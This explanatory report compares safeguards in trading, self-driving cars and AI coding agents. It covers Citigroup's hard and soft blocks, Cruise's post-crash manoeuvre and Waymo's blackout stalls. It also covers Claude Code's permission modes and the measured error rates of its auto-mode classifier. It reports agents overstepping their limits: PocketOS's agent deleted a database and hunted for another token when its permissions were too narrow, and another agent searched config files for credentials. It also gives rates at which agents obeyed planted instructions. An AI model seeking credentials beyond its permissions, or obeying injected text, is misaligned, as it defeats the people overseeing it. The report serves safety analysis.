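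Trading venues need their own controls in case a member's controls fail. EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation require venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have ways of managing volatility. The best-known way is the trading halt, which pauses trading in one share or a whole market after a sharp price move. A venue must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel that member's unexecuted orders.

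A halt gives people time to think before anyone has identified the cause. That could have helped on 6 May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. But a halt also interrupts traders who have done nothing wrong, and it responds to prices, which are an imperfect sign of a fault. Knight bought some stocks and sold others in similar amounts, so its trading might never have triggered a halt that depended on a fall in the whole market. Halts on single stocks would have had larger price moves to respond to, since 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading in them.

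### Citigroup: hard blocks and dismissed warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the order.

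| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered 349 stock orders worth | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Citigroup's trading system rejected 7 more, because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm received 284 orders | $189 billion |
| Later checks suspended 242 of them | $163 billion |
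| The algorithm sold, before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's software listed both kinds in one pop-up of 711 warnings, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of UK banks, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click, much as users of coding tools dismiss permission prompts. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

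The trader had some reason to do this, having checked the order's value in another field, which showed −58,000,000, about the expected figure. Because a data feed was down, the software had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by their price. The warning about the order's total value gave no amount, also because market data were missing. A safer design would refuse any order it cannot value.

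The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order's value, but they checked each stock separately. The 349 stock orders averaged about $1.3 billion, and the limit for each was $2 billion, so most passed. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on an order's total value. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by the time of the incident its limit was $4 billion, low enough to cancel the whole order. Citigroup gave London the same limit within two weeks and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

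Even the new total limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. It has to leave room for the largest legitimate trades, so it can prevent a disaster but not every expensive mistake. Tighter hard limits would also block more legitimate orders. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup loosened an automatic check that suspended trading in a stock, raising the trigger from a 5% price move to 15%. The change may have been reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for over two years, and the 5% trigger would have reduced the mistaken sales. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance whether they have automated controls to reverse temporary changes to credit limits.

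Citigroup's monitoring teams did not stop the trade either. One team, covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, raised the matter by e-mail about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the error alone after noticing an unexpected position.

The algorithm spread the sales over the day, which probably saved Citigroup a great deal of money. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. European share prices fell sharply during those minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Knight had started with only 212 small orders, but nothing slowed its trading, and it lost nearly ten times as much. The UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

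These cases, like the collections of agent incidents, cannot show how often limits succeed, because regulators don't publish a notice when a hard block stops a typing error. The Citigroup order is still unusually informative because it passed through several controls in a row, and the regulators recorded what each one stopped.

### How far the analogy goes

Every order to buy or sell shares names a security, a direction and a quantity, and a broker's software can usually multiply the quantity by a known price. The software can therefore judge the size of an order without knowing the reason for it. By contrast, nothing in the request that deleted PocketOS's database indicated that it would affect all of a company's records, and a cap of one deletion a day would not have blocked it.

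Firms can also judge what is normal from past trading. One of Citigroup's warnings compared an order with the number of shares usually traded in a day. A general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as tidying a folder and booking a flight, so there may be no typical value on which to base a limit.

Trading also takes place at a limited number of venues, which can slow or suspend a member whatever is wrong with its software. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires each venue to have a policy on cancelling transactions as well as orders, so there is some provision for undoing trades after the commit point. AI agents have no equivalent venue that controls access to all the e-mail accounts, databases and websites they can reach. A cloud provider or a bank can slow or suspend an agent only on its own service.

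A mistaken trade is also easier to repair, because the firm can usually sell what it should not have bought. Knight lost only about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, though the positions were so large that this loss was ruinous. An agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger has no comparable way to undo the mistake.

Adaptability may matter less, though it is the difference people stress most often. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical trading algorithms, which carry out fixed strategies, with agents that adapt theirs as conditions change. But Power Peg followed fixed rules and still did something nobody at Knight expected. The market access rule applies to the orders, whether a fixed program or a language model produced them. Adaptability matters more when a system has other ways to act. A trading algorithm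 normally only sends orders through the connections its firm has built, while PocketOS's agent searched for another token when its own permissions were too narrow. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off, in which a system with a narrower range of functions can safely act with more autonomy.

Caps on amount and rate can also be applied to AI agents wherever their actions can be counted or measured, such as in dollars, e-mails, deleted records or hours of rented computing. If a company lets its agent pay up to $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day, these caps would stop a payment that a misread figure had made 1,000 times too large, as is suspected in the Lobstar Wilde case, but not an ordinary payment to the wrong account. The daily cap is also needed because a large total can pass a limit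 that checks each item separately, as the Citigroup order showed. A cap on the rate gives people time to notice errors that the other caps miss.

The principle of placing checks outside the algorithm also applies to AI agents. The counter that should have stopped Power Peg was part of the algorithm's own code, and Power Peg lost it when Knight reorganised that code. Knight's checks on customers' orders stayed in place but ran too early, before SMARS turned 212 orders into millions. An agent can multiply its actions in the same way. If it writes a script that sends 10,000 e-mails, a harness that counts only the agent's requests will count one command. The cap has to apply where the e-mails are sent, for example in the mail service.

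Finally, the rules make a firm responsible for each order. A broker answers for all trading under its identifier, and European firms must be able to trace an order to its source. Developers can make agents' actions traceable by giving each agent its own credentials, which would also let them stop one agent without stopping the rest. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the model, another the harness and a third the account.

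### Language-model agents in trading

US regulators have so far applied existing principles to AI agents instead of writing new limits for them. *GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report that FINRA published in December 2025, states that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what agents can do and deciding where a person must be involved, but does not prescribe any particular limit.

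In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. This strengthens the case for hard limits, since an experienced employee might hesitate over an order that looks absurd, although the Citigroup trader did not.

In May 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, similarly said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. According to Coinlive's summary of his speech at an OECD event, he also described agents that trade at superhuman speed with compliance built into their code. If that means the agent's own code, Power Peg's missing counter is a reason not to rely on those built-in checks alone.

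The principle of responsibility faced a test on 27 May 2026, when Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage popular with private investors, began to let customers connect AI agents made by other companies. Each agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money that the customer puts there. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood warns, however, that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time and that customers could lose their entire investment. It also says that it does not supervise or audit the agents and that customers bear all the risk.

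The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* raises the question of how the market access rule applies to such trades. The rule's text answers at least part of this question, because it covers customers' orders and makes no exception for those from an AI agent. The broker that sends these orders to an exchange must therefore still check them. But the rule's financial limits mainly protect the broker and the market, so an agent could lose a customer's savings through hundreds of small, correctly priced trades and still pass every check.

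In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC about this gap. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes for agents, whether a broker's duties change when the customer supplies the agent, and whether many agents trained on similar data might all trade in the same direction. A cap on each account would do little to prevent that last problem, because the agents could move the market together while each stayed within its own limit.

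The letter asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by 13 August. It also points out a weakness in Atkins's principle, because nobody has settled who "deploys" an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two. In October, the SEC's director of investment management told investment advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

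Professional traders seem to be in less of a hurry than private investors to use AI agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported in November that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk that an agent goes rogue.

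## Self-driving cars: a wrong inference at Cruise and the duty to reach a safe stop

Cutting a trading algorithm's connection to the market stops its orders at once, though it may leave the firm holding shares it does not want. A self-driving car is harder to stop safely because halting in the wrong place can cause a crash or block a fire engine. Its software has to find a safe place to stop and bring the car there.

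In San Francisco in October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved when it should have stayed where it was and dragged a woman about 20 feet. In December 2025, cars operated in the city by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had the opposite problem. They stood still in traffic while they waited for a person to confirm that they could go.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

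The fullest account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published with an engineering annex by the consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm did not interview the regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merges the timelines of the two documents and recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

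At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver then fled.

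| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
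| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid her completely, the software would have had to send a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was the moment she landed in the lane. Koopman replies that stopping in time was therefore physically possible, but it would have left the software no time to recognise what had landed there.

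He criticizes the car's behavior in the preceding seconds more strongly. While the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The higher speed left it less time to stop. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how such a collision might affect the car's lane.

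### A safety manoeuvre based on a wrong inference

Exponent and Koopman agree that the car should not have moved again after it stopped. Two errors led to the movement.

The first error concerned the pedestrian's position. After an impact, the software used the object's last tracked position to decide which side of the car had been hit. Just before this impact, the car's laser sensors detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but because it treated this as a side collision, it chose the milder response of pulling over in the outermost lane.

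The second error was in the map, which had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of that label the software did not accept the place where it had stopped. The car set off again after a twentieth of a second.

Pulling over is a safety measure meant to get a car out of traffic after a collision. The Cruise car pulled over based on a wrong record of where the pedestrian was. Exponent found no broken part and no software fault that could have contributed, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong. Recognising her as a human being would not have helped either without her correct location, because the software already responded to any object other than a vehicle as if it might be a person.

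The car could have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because her body held it back and one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. This check needed no information about the pedestrian, which is a good reason to keep simple checks that do not rely on the main system's model of its surroundings.

Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around a car and help it when it was in difficulty. They connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should wait briefly for their help, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have chosen the quick pull-over because the public had criticized the company when its cars stopped and blocked traffic in earlier incidents.

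Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. The company said its update would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Its representatives planned to show a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept two key regulators from seeing the last part: California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them. At a later meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, the video played properly. The officials soon noticed that the car moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise replayed the video as many as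 six times.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without a driver. Its stated reasons were that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's vehicles would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had hindered the department's work by failing to disclose the pull-over. Cruise could still test its cars with a human safety driver. A few days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

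Federal rules also required written reports covering the time before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first two reports left out the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission through the video it had requested from Cruise, and imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The video was more useful than Cruise's reports, just as the record of an agent's actions is more useful than the agent's explanation of its own mistake.

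California's utilities regulator, which licenses paid passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Cruise settled a federal criminal charge for a further $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise carried out a safety compliance programme.

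The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. In the later agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Companies sometimes have other reasons to settle, but this admission makes the firm's conclusion hard to rely on.

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, arguably forced Cruise to shut down its operations.

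### Permits and operating limits

Before a driverless car can carry passengers in California, its manufacturer must tell the DMV the car's operational design domain, meaning the areas and conditions in which it is designed to drive. The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer must get approval again before expanding the area. The operational design domain is a kind of action limit. It keeps the car out of places nobody has assessed it for, though it does not make the car's inferences more reliable.

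A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs approval from the utilities regulator. It must submit a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how passengers can get help during a ride. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records both approvals for Waymo to serve more of Northern and Southern California and use a new type of vehicle. The DMV gave its approval on 21 November 2025, and the commission's staff approved the updated safety plan almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026.

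San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars might block its buses or trolley tracks, and cited the power cut of 20 December 2025 as an example. The commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that broader policy belonged in a separate rule-making process. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut. The staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved the plan after receiving its answer. This division of work may be legally sound, but the staff's decision did not address the agency's concern about blocked tracks.

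Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also relies on approval in advance. It sets up certification schemes for vehicles and their operators, and provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the vehicles.

A test can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called the sequence of events on 2 October an "insane hypothetical". Regulators who approve vehicles in advance therefore also need honest incident reports, so that they can restrict or withdraw a permit when something happens that no test included.

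### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip must reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman explains that SAE J3016, an engineering standard, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

The best place to stop also depends on what the car can still do. Cruise's software distinguished five levels of lost ability. With a minor fault, a car could finish its shift. With a more serious one, it would pull over. If the main driving system failed completely, it would stop quickly in its own lane, because trying to reach the kerb would be more dangerous. This order is sensible, but it works only if the software has correctly identified the situation. Koopman proposes that, before moving again after a collision, the car should locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist,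 including anyone who might be underneath it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith criticises the standard for setting no minimum requirement, so a car stopped in a busy lane might satisfy it. He has been calling for a minimum for four years. He says a car that simply pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, which needs a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which can reach safety by itself.

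### Waymo's cars in the power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car uses an approval gate, asking a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed and waiting for the answer.

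Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog and delayed responses. In its reply to the utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon without causing much trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

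Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo stresses that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and it gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits, so we can't tell from the figures how many stops the backlog caused. Waymo's admission is still credible, because the company had little to gain from making it to its regulator.

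Waymo later told city supervisors that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, waits would stay short. At 150, the queue would grow by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars would be waiting and the next to join would wait about two minutes (300 ÷ 140). The 30 seconds and the request rates are invented, but the example shows how a small excess of requests can leave hundreds of cars waiting. Stopped cars also block other cars, which can make the delays worse. Smith noticed some Waymo cars blocking others in pictures of the outage.

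A company with enough staff for an average day, when cars need help at different times, may have too few when a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he called the stoppage an "operational management failure". That seems fair, although the designers also chose to make the cars wait for an answer from staff, which is harmless only if the answer comes quickly.

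Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. At a city hearing summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the company apologised and agreed that cities rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

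Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for approval less often in the same conditions that overloaded the approval process. Waymo's record with dark signals gives some support for this change, but the company must now rely more on the cars' own decisions in a blackout, when other drivers are behaving unpredictably.

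### What makes driving easier to control

Driving is a bounded task. A car may meet countless situations, but it can only steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and its permit limits where it may drive. Reed and colleagues contrast this with agentic AI, a general-purpose technology that companies adapt to many uses, and warn against drawing general conclusions from rules made for a single activity. A regulator would learn very little about what an agent does from a permit for "an AI agent", but a permit for an agent that pays approved invoices from one account could be nearly as specific as a car's.

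Self-driving companies can also count miles, which gives their accidents the denominator that the collections of agent incidents lack. By December 2025 Waymo had a record of more than 100 million driverless miles. Serious accidents are rare, however, so even a long record can leave much uncertainty. The collision of October 2023 was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. If such injuries happen at random, on average once every *m* miles, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is

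Pr[no injury in *d* miles] = e^(−*d*/*m*)

With *d* at five million, a 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from about 1.4 million to about 200 million miles. Cruise could not tell from its record whether its cars would injure a pedestrian every 1.4 million miles or were more than a hundred times safer. An agent's developer has an even harder problem, because ten million file searches provide almost no evidence of how the agent will handle its first data migration.

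The third advantage is that engineers can describe a safe state for a car, even if the standard defines it loosely. A car parked at the kerb can usually stay there for an hour without hurting anyone.

### A safe state for an agent halfway through a task

An agent that makes a payment is easy to halt safely until the commit point, when its software sends the request to the bank. If someone halts the agent after that point but before the software has recorded the bank's answer, the agent may pay the same invoice twice when the task is restarted. To reach a safe state, the harness has to check with the bank whether the payment went through and record the answer before it stops. Developers can also guard against double payment by giving each payment a unique number, provided that the bank's system refuses a second request with the same number.

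An agent moving customer records to a new database might delete each old record after copying it. A halt halfway through would then leave the company with two incomplete databases, and there may be no safe place to stop until the job is finished. A better plan is to keep the old database in use, copy everything, check the copy and only then switch over. Until the switch, the harness can stop the migration at any time and discard the copy. After the switch, going back would lose any new orders unless someone first copied them into the old database. The developer therefore has to provide a safe state when planning the migration, because a stop command cannot create one.

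The Cruise collision shows how automatic clean-up can cause harm. The car pulled over because its software had misjudged where the pedestrian was. Similarly, a program that responds to an error by deleting the "unfinished copy" could delete the live database if it has confused the two. Before any such step, the harness should use the database system, not the agent's own record of the task, to check which database customers are using.

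If the answer is unclear, the harness can freeze the task and ask a person. But as Waymo found, a paused system can do harm while it waits. A database migration often locks records during copying so that nobody can change them. If the agent halts at night with records still locked, customers may be unable to place orders until someone arrives in the morning. The harness should release the locks before it waits, or set a time after which it abandons the copy and returns to the old database.

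## Asking a person first: permission prompts in Claude Code

Waymo's cars stood waiting because the company had too few people to answer their requests. A developer using a coding agent is usually there to answer, but may get hundreds of requests in a day and start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code originally required the developer's approval for most commands. In 2026 Anthropic changed the default so that a second model decides whether to approve them, and it has published error rates for both methods.

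### How the harness decides a request

Claude Code's harness compares each action the model requests with rules that the developer or their employer has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes the harness ask for consent, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule matches, it runs read-only commands and, in Manual mode, asks a person about most others.

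Suppose a developer has written one rule, which denies every command that begins with "rm", the standard command for deleting files. The agent asks to run "npm test", which starts the project's automated tests. No rule matches, and the command is not on the harness's list of read-only commands, so the harness shows it to the developer. The developer can approve it once, approve all later uses, switch to auto mode or refuse. Approving all later uses saves an allow rule, so the tests then run without a prompt.

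The agent then asks to run "rm -r build", which deletes a folder of old output. The deny rule matches this command, so the harness blocks it without asking anyone. If the agent puts both commands on one line, the harness checks each one and blocks the whole line.

The developer cannot add an exception for the build folder, because in Claude Code an allow rule never overrides a deny rule. Docker's *Permissions* describes a similar system that checks allow rules before ask rules. A command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would run without a prompt in Docker's system, but Claude Code would prompt the user first.

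These rules match the text of a command, and a model can write the same operation in several ways. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and is not a security boundary. It recommends a sandbox for a firmer limit, where the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach.

### Permission modes

A permission mode sets what the agent may do without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six.

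| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that a second model approves; edits normally wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything that the second model does not block |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
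| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Developers can switch on bypass mode with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host system. Deny and ask rules still apply, and the harness still prompts the user before deleting a critical folder such as the home directory.

Anthropic explains that if nobody answers that last prompt within two minutes, the harness refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. Refusing a deletion leaves everything as it was, whereas a car that waits for an answer may block the road. A newer setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, removes this prompt too.

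### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% by August. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single command. However, a developer may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous.

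Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They were told it was a coding study, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

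Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Most testers added very little protection, as did the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

The study supported a change Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. Developers guarding their own live database would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because they were equally low from the start, but the testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

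Many developers avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had used bypass mode or turned off prompts for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without a second model to check the agent's actions, these developers would often have no check.

### Auto mode: a second model as judge

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August, and by November recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in it on every plan.

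The harness still applies the developer's rules first, though it suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then permits most reading and most edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review afterwards. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. Anthropic has since changed the harness so that, before a command that could discard unsaved work in a code repository,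 the classifier also receives information on whether there is any.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first is quick, outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

The default rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Examples include mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to the structure of a live database. The user can authorise some of these actions, but has to be specific. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

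In an example from Anthropic's incident log that resembles the PocketOS case, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block such a search, but PocketOS was using Cursor's agent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking a person for permission.

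### How often the second model is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates with its March description.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff: share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

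The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would block 83 of those, along with about 400 harmless actions, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. Letting the agent try again after a block therefore makes more sense than ending the session.

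Anthropic later examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Independent researchers found much higher error rates when requests were vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership.

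The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The test requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these are not error rates for everyday work. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know whose files they meant, but this only helps if they read the permission prompt.

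Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and asked the checkers to judge the same actions again. Claude Code's checker now missed 8% of the forbidden actions, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's between 20% and 26%. Wrongful blocks fell to 2% or 3%. A stronger checking model without the stated scope had not reduced misses for Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents themselves received the scope and restarted the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

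### Similar checks at OpenAI and Cursor

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without asking anyone. When an action needs to go beyond the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether to approve it in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Neither set of figures measures how often the decisions were right.

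Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs that compared how often attacks succeeded with and without automated review. With full access and no reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed harmful instructions planted in material it read in 19% of attempts. With Auto-review, the rate was 5.8%. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

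### From approving steps to interrupting

In February 2026, before auto mode existed, Anthropic published a study of tool calls in which it rated 0.8% as irreversible and 73% as involving a person. It also found that 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

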